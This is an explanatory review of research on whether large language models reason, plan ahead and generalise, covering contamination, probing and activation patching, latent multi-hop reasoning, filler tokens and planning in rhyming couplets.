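# Whether large language models can reason, plan ahead and generalise beyond their training data

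## Language models, and what counts as reasoning, planning and generalising

A large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Llama, is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These models answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems, and researchers have argued for years about what happens inside the network when they do. They disagree about whether a model reasons, in the sense of working through steps; whether it plans, by preparing for words it has yet to write; and whether it generalises, so that its methods work on problems unlike those in its training data. People use all three words loosely in everyday speech, and some of the arguments are more about what the words mean than about the models.

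### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program samples a word, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the probability that the next word is "the" is 0.77. Models actually work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

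Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains, gives the probability of a whole string. For a text x made of the tokens x_1 to x_T:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

In the example, the chance that the text continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any source of text, including a human writer. So the fact that a model produces one token at a time does not show whether, or how far, it plans ahead.

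The network that computes these probabilities is usually a transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector at every position twice. Attention adds information from other positions in the text, more from some and less from others, and it can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. A feed-forward network then adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector after layer ℓ is

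$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

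*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers. Gaperon therefore updates its vector for each new token 32 times, whether the question is easy or hard. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model has to continue it through the tokens it writes.

A base model is trained only to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers turn one into a reasoning model, and the team published the data and intermediate versions for every stage. Their base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code, then from 100 billion more with extra mathematics and programming. The team next trained it to imitate long written solutions, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning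 with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The resulting model writes out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its final answer. Text prediction took about 47 of the project's 56 days. The team had already included some written reasoning in the later part of the base model's data, so the two kinds of model are less distinct than their names suggest.

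### Working definitions

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 300 papers and found that researchers mostly judge reasoning by behaviour, such as whether a model can keep up a coherent chain of inferences or revise a conclusion on new evidence. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is that reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results on which the answer depends. For example, a system can work out 17 × 6 by calculating 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, then adding them to get 102. If someone changes the 42 to 48, a system that uses that result will answer 108, while one that has memorised the product will still answer 102, even if it writes out the steps. The intermediate results may appear in the text or exist only as activations, in which case the reasoning is called latent.

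A model plans when a later goal shapes its earlier output. It may write the plan down, for example as an outline. For plans that a model does not write down, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. The model must contain a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must also shape the text leading up to the word. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it causes the model to write "accountant" and also to choose "an" over "a". "The capital of Texas is Austin" probably fails the second condition. A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it has processed "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

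A model generalises when it succeeds on cases that differ from its training data in a stated way. The term means little unless that difference is stated, because a model can handle one kind of change and fail at another.

| Shift | Problems in training | Problem in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Surface wording | 3 + 4 | Ann has three pears and buys four more. How many has she now? |
| Length | Sums of two to five numbers | A sum of fifty numbers |
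| New combination | Additions such as 3 + 4 and, separately, multiplications such as 7 × 5 | (3 + 4) × 5 |
| New rule | Ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 4, where the question states that "+" now means "multiply" (answer: 12) |

These categories divide further. *Length* can mean the size of the input or the number of steps. The puzzles in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) include an operation that moves a string's first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A test can lengthen the string to APPLE or change the number of operations the model must perform. A shift can also change only how common different inputs are, while the skill required stays the same. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports such a test on search trees, which store numbers in order. The researchers trained a model on trees of one typical shape,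 then varied how lopsided the trees were. The trained model outperformed the base model without this training at every setting.

Following new rules is a separate difficulty when they conflict with habits learned in training. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests this by giving a model formal rules for a programming language, then changing what familiar operator symbols mean. A large drop in accuracy indicates that the model relied on those habits instead of the rules it was given.

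### Why "not in the training data" is hard to establish

Researchers can call a test problem new only if they know what the model was trained on. Most developers do not publish their training data, which run to trillions of tokens. Contamination is the presence of test problems in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that it can also mislead research on reinforcement learning, because random rewards may seem to work as well as correct ones if the base model was already trained on the test problems.

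Removing exact copies of test items from training data can leave equivalent items behind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates". These are training items that are worded differently from a test item but have the same underlying logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the base model's training data and all of the data used in later training. They used another language model to classify the closest matches, and checked its results against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. They found a duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5%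 of the duplicates. They also found at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test word for word in one dataset, an error that the Olmo team has since corrected.

The MBPP figure is less surprising than it sounds. One of the benchmark's exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. It hardly makes sense to call problems this common "unseen". The contest problems are stronger evidence, though the easier ones were again more likely to have a duplicate.

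Contamination also raised scores on problems that had no duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Scores on a related test stayed flat, but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored 28% on it and guessing gives about 24%. With duplicates at the rate they estimate for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000, the gain on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points. A model can thus improve at the style of a particular test without improving much at the ability behind it, so a high score on a well-known public test is poor evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation. To avoid this problem, experimenters can train small models on data they generated themselves, alter well-known problems, or invent tasks with unpublished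 rules.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Even a clean test measures only a model's answers, and different processes can produce the same answer, so some researchers study the model's activations. The most common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or which word will come later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

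A probe can predict a model's later output even when the model has not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a hypothetical model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After "4", a probe could easily predict that "10" will appear three tokens later, but the model needs no plan to produce it because it only has to add two each time.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether a successful probe is a sign of planning, as Dong and colleagues had taken it to be in earlier work. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could often predict which of four animals was coming. For Llama-3 8B, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced the activations at that position, at every layer, with those from a prompt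 that had led to a different animal. If the activations there had fixed the choice, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and mostly the animal did not change. A likely explanation is that the probe detected where the story was heading, which makes some animals more probable, and that the model settled on one only later. Hanna and Ameisen allow that several features might together determine the animal, in which case changing one position would miss some of them.

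This kind of substitution is called activation patching. Other interventions set some of the activations to zero, or push them in a chosen direction (steering). Interventions are needed because probes can detect information that the model barely uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which researchers erased a property from a model's activations and performance barely suffered, although probes had detected the property well. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In their last layer, probes could read the count from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer at places where probes found little trace of the count. Patching alone would not be enough either, since it shows that a place matters but not what information is there.

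### Pattern matching against reasoning

Sceptics hold that language models match patterns and do not reason. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a model as a fixed rule that turns a context of limited length into probabilities for the next token. On that view, text that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities in the rule and is not guaranteed to be logically consistent. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a model to a student who has seen many worked examples and can solve a new problem in the same format without understanding it. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects some of the substantial evidence for the sceptics' side: neural networks learned a mapping but failed on new combinations, models learned "A is B" but could not supply "B is A", and accuracy swung widely after trivial changes of format.

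Højer is right that there is no guarantee of consistency. But describing a model as a fixed rule from input to output doesn't establish whether it produces intermediate results or whether its answer depends on them. A pocket calculator also fits that description, and it carries digits from one column to the next. Settling either question requires examining what happens between input and output.

The models' failures are also hard to interpret because people fail in similar ways. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time, but fewer than 1% did when the scene had stew instead of coffee. The models tended to make errors on the same kinds of scene. Inattention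 does not explain the human errors, because people in a second group often repeated their mistakes when asked the same question again.

Studdiford and Lupyan then patched individual attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer. Some heads responded to the abstract relation in a scene ("north of" versus "south of") and others to its content (a painting versus a mountain), so the models held both kinds of information. Switching off the content heads made a model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the abstract heads made less difference than switching off heads at random. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

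It is unclear how widely this finding applies. The study mainly measured how closely models' answers matched people's, including their mistakes, and the model it examined in most detail averaged only 61% correct, against 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less, but the study did not examine their internal workings. It therefore explains why a middling model makes human-like mistakes, but not how better models avoid them.

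Pattern matching can be part of reasoning. Someone who works out 17 × 6 in steps recalls 7 × 6 = 42 as a familiar pattern, then adds it to 60 to get 102. Patterns also differ in how abstract they are. "A glass that falls will break" is tied to its content, whereas "if X is north of Y, then Y is south of X" holds for any X and Y. A system that matched abstract patterns and passed each result on to the next step would be reasoning by the definition above. Researchers still disagree about how abstract a model's patterns are and how many steps it can chain before it makes an error.

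## Multi-step inference without written steps

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing any intermediate steps. It may have first identified the state as Texas and then the capital of Texas as Austin, or Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in its training data that it could produce the answer without identifying the state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the model's activations to test these explanations and found signs of both.

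### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues use an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal signals influenced which others while the model processed one prompt. They considered Haiku's individual neurons too hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to imitate its feed-forward layers using 30 million units called features. Few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects later ones, discard the weak links and group similar features by hand. The second network takes its attention patterns from Haiku, so the graph doesn't explain how they form, and "error nodes" represent whatever the network fails to reproduce. Because the imitation is imperfect, a graph is a hypothesis about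 Haiku, which the researchers test by changing activations in Haiku itself.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly.

The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the name-a-capital features almost unchanged, and Haiku wrote the capital of some other state. Suppressing the name-a-capital features made it write something that was not a capital. In the most direct test, they ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones,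 and Haiku wrote "Sacramento".

The answer changed to match the altered intermediate result, as in the 17 × 6 example, so by that standard Haiku reasoned here. The shortcut also makes "Austin" more likely, so the swap does not measure how much the two-step route normally contributes. One prompt also does not show how common such reasoning is. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that they published the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

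### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku also adds two-digit numbers in a single pass, using a method not taught in school. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 from features for "near 36" and "near 60". Another path handles only the last digits, like a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Haiku writes 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

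When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced this longer exchange too and found the same features active as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add by whatever method improved its predictions.

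The last-digit features are abstract enough to work outside written sums. The feature for "6 plus 9" becomes active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. When it is given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards writing "9", but because the expression continues, they also feed the features that produce 27.

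### Knowing two facts and failing to combine them

Researchers call each fact in such a chain a hop, so the Dallas question has two. Models often fail these questions even when they can answer each half. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions about real-world facts. It could supply both facts separately for 1,029 of the two-hop questions, but got 420 of those (41%) wrong. With four hops, it got 397 of 672 (59%) wrong.

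One explanation is that the model finds the intermediate answer too late to use it. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, each with its own parameters. Suppose that only layers 8 to 12 can turn "Texas" into "Austin". If the question names Texas, those layers can use the name directly. But if the model has to derive "Texas" from "Dallas", and finishes only at layer 15, the layers that could supply the capital have already run. Biran and colleagues proposed this account in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model another chance to use the layers in between. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks report in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that this corrected up to 66% of the answers the model had got wrong.

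Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the idea with invented entities and relations, so they controlled every fact. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all the single facts and on two-hop questions built from only some of them. The network learned every fact, but some never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
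|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only alone | Used in combinations | Rises later in training |
| Used in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance throughout |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance throughout |

Generalisation depended mostly on whether training had used the second fact in combinations. On two-hop questions, the network had derived the intermediate answer by layer 5. On single-fact questions, it had already found the final answer by then, and the upper layers only converted that answer into output. The upper layers were therefore trained to look up a fact from an intermediate answer only when a two-hop training question required it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, in effect running the same layers twice, the network generalised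 in all four cases. This supports the "too late" account and adds that the upper layers had been trained on the second fact, but only in a form that did not require them to look it up.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in ordinary English. They generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on them. The models correctly answered 97% of questions such as "When was X born?" but almost no two-hop questions, such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" The researchers then added text that linked some people directly to their friends' details. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, though accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2%. For people the added text left out, two-hop accuracy never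 exceeded 2%.

Text that spelled out the friend's name helped only in combination with text that left the name out, as the test questions do. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations tied to particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. That conclusion may be too strong, because they allowed friendships only within each group, so no fact about the left-out people had ever been part of a combination. Their experiment matches the bottom row of the table above and does not test the second row, where Zhang's network made progress.

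The account of one hop after another fits longer chains less well. Liu and colleagues inserted Llama's activations into a separate prompt and checked which names the model then produced. In two-hop questions, the intermediate answer first became readable at about layer 5, on average, and the final answer at about layer 10. In four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at about layer 4, slightly before the first intermediate one. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Their interventions indicate that this early recall influenced the choice, especially in the weaker model and on longer chains. Some of the correct four-hop answers may therefore be guesses based on association.

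Such guesses can spoil any test that uses real facts. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could write "United States" because the actress and the country often appear in the same documents, without identifying the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, and they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts, which rule out the shortcut. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That fits the small-model results if the real facts had already appeared in many combinations during training, which seems likely.

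### When the prompt supplies the facts

These failures all involve facts stored in a model's parameters, but Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Some were transformers, and the others were linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending back to it.

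The test has seven short sentences. Three give birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three link other people to the first three, such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete the seventh, "Bob was born in the year of". Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3%. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, no design reliably beat that rate. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but only when the prompt contained nothing else, and most of that gain disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text. Every other model stayed within 5 points of guessing. Neither different wordings nor hybrids of the two designs helped. When the prompt stated the birth year directly and contained no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1%.

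Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the gap between knowing facts and combining them does not arise for facts in the prompt, but Allen-Zhu's runs show that it can. The cause cannot be where the parameters store a fact, since these facts are in the prompt. A related problem might be the cause, because the attention heads that search the prompt also sit in particular layers. Allen-Zhu blames the training data and recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining. These were base models, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards. The result shows that models learn this skill slowly from ordinary text, but it does not show whether larger models acquire it.

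### What filler tokens add

A model that must answer immediately can get some extra computation from meaningless text placed between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The model computes activations at each of these filler tokens, and the answer position can attend to them. This allows more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent ones. The number of layers still limits the length of that sequence, because a layer can use only what earlier layers produced, at any position.

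Tests on earlier commercial models found no benefit from filler. Brauer and colleagues found one in two large open-weight models, with no special training.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not given |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
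| Small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Each row gives an example or description of its task, and the accuracy without and with filler. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question had no effect.

Brauer and colleagues also decoded the activations at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek had to add two atomic numbers, one number appeared early in the filler, the other later, and the sum just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing. In these cases, the model had retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

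To check whether the filler activations mattered, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied these activations from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the activations came from typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. The activations therefore influence the result, although the model evidently has other ways of reaching its answer.

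### How many steps frontier models manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) measured how well commercial models answer multi-step questions with no chain of thought. A two-hop question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon). A three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died (37). Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and paired facts that are unlikely to occur together.

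| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% with two hops and 3.9% with three. With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked a response wrong if it returned any reasoning, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

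Models do better when they can look up facts in parallel than when one lookup depends on another. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts when asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. They did worse when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires another lookup after the addition. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

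In Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, from December 2025, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, again without writing any steps. For the best models, that time had been doubling every nine months. A language model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

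These scores are probably compatible with the small-model failures. The controlled experiments keep some facts out of every combination in training, and the models fail on those facts. But most well-known facts appear in many combinations in a frontier model's training text. One of Greenblatt's questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium (1937). That pairing is new, but the 1937 prize has probably been the second step of some other inference in the training text. This corresponds to the top row of the table from Zhang's experiment, where even an eight-layer network succeeds. This explanation predicts higher scores on two-hop questions about better-known facts. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on such questions, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Outsiders cannot check the explanation without access to the training data.

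Size and later training probably matter too. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Allen-Zhu's models did far worse on a similar task. The result also suggests that much of the difficulty with longer chains comes from having to recall the facts from the parameters at the right moment.

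Developers could give a model more sequential steps by running the same layers repeatedly, as Zhang and colleagues did. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network of this kind that decides whether one point in a diagram connects to another. After training on chains of one to five links, it was perfect on chains of eight but did no better than chance at ten. Information can cross only one link per repetition, so the network needs at least as many repetitions as links. A wider version succeeded at ten links, so the failure there was not due to this limit.

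OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already work this way. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the model uses the technique, under the name "recurrent depth". Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) treats the architecture as a rumour. Greenblatt's tests predate Astra, so they may understate how many unwritten steps the newest models can take.

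## Choosing a later word before writing up to it

A model that writes rhyming verse has to end a line on a particular sound, and the words before it have to make sense. It could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could pick the rhyming word first and write a line that leads up to it. The finished poem may look the same either way, so researchers have examined the activations of models completing couplets. Much of the causal evidence on latent planning comes from this work.

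### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, a token that Haiku processes before it writes any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the sound and the topic combining only at the last moment to favour "rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later raise the probability of "rabbit" as the final word. In the middle of the line, they also activate features for comparisons, which makes "like" more probable.

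The researchers tested this by changing activations in Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "a powerful habit", and the comparison disappeared because the new ending did not need one. They also suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

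They then injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and Haiku's own second line had ended in "night". With "rabbit" injected, the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", which no longer rhymed but still led naturally to the injected word. Other lines fit the injected word less well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, for example, Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". The researchers list one line ending in "hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

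The carrot couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model's internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation shapes the words leading up to that word.

It is less clear how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Haiku may have improvised the others, or the network they trained to imitate it may lack features for those words. The 70% figure does not show how often Haiku plans, because it measures how well Haiku uses a word that the researchers have inserted. Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and later studies have turned to open models.

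### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for simpler cases of planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They studied five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" before "accountant".

Of the 458 answers, 105 need "an". Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but that required no planning, since always writing "a" would get them all right. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better on "an", but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right.

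In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" are active before the article and feed into features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had previously got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion models, which seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default. The effects became much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so that those for "accountant" could influence the output only directly. This indicates that the intermediate "an" features matter.

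The small models failed even though they had the necessary knowledge. In a second task, some dogs leave and the model has to complete "Now there", which needs "is" if one dog remains and "are" otherwise. The smallest models wrote "are" and then the correct number, producing "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect their choice of verb. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models chose the right verb every time.

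One could object that "an accountant" is in effect a single long word to the model, so writing it takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that "is 1 dog left" is a much less plausible unit, and their interventions worked there too. Still, these plans are short, since the planned word comes immediately after the one it affects. The ability is also inconsistent. On a Spanish version that required "el" or "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the few planning features the researchers found had little effect.

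Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report signs of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with a simpler kind of steering that needs no trained features. To push a model from the answer "an eye" towards "a heart", they recorded its activations on 13 questions about each noun and took the difference between the averages:

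$$s = 1.5 \times (\bar{h}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{h}_{\text{eye}})$$

Here each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector at one layer and one position, such as the question mark. The researchers then added s at that layer and position while the model processed a new question about eyes. All 23 models became more likely to answer "heart" and, before that, to write "a" instead of "an".

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the proportions of "a" and "an", which it can do even in a model that often picks the wrong article. They kept only easy questions and first showed the models one example answer with each article. Their test does not rule out that the vector for "heart" promotes "a" directly, without the model planning the noun.

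They addressed a similar worry in Gemma3 27B, one of Google's open models, with a question about seven keys of which four are lost. Steering made the model write "Now there is" in 93% of its answers and go on to "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". So the steering vector carried information about the number as well as the verb. This was a favourable example, because steering changed the number in fewer than 10% of cases across all the prompts.

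### Do open models write towards a rhyme?

Rhymes require a longer plan, because the rhyming word usually comes about eight tokens after the line break. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines written by a larger Qwen model. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. Its activations suggested that it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features marking the approaching end caused attention to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers switched these features on early, most of the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon.

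The researchers then steered the models by replacing the features for one sound at the end of the first line with those for another. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had been chosen to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely.

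Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They steered models between ten groups of rhyming words. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word without steering. "Bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even without the first line. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than chance.

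The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, so the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it, which is backward planning. A shared topic could link a line to its rhyme without any planning, since a line about a bird may well lead to "sing", but it does not explain this change because the steered and ordinary lines followed the same first lines.

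This test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's. They left the first line in view and steered the model strongly while it chose its last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words just before it. Their rule for identifying rhyme features also missed many of them, whereas this test uses a difference between averages, which includes whatever distinguishes the two groups of lines.

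Even so, the preparation appears to cover only the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. In four couplets, changing only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the choice between the old and new wording. The heads usually influenced the output only towards the end of the second line. Qwen-3 14B sometimes has features for a specific word, such as "night", that become active just before it writes "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the model as it continued children's stories, it sometimes added a suitable phrase, as in "She saw a cat in the night". But only about 10% of its outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

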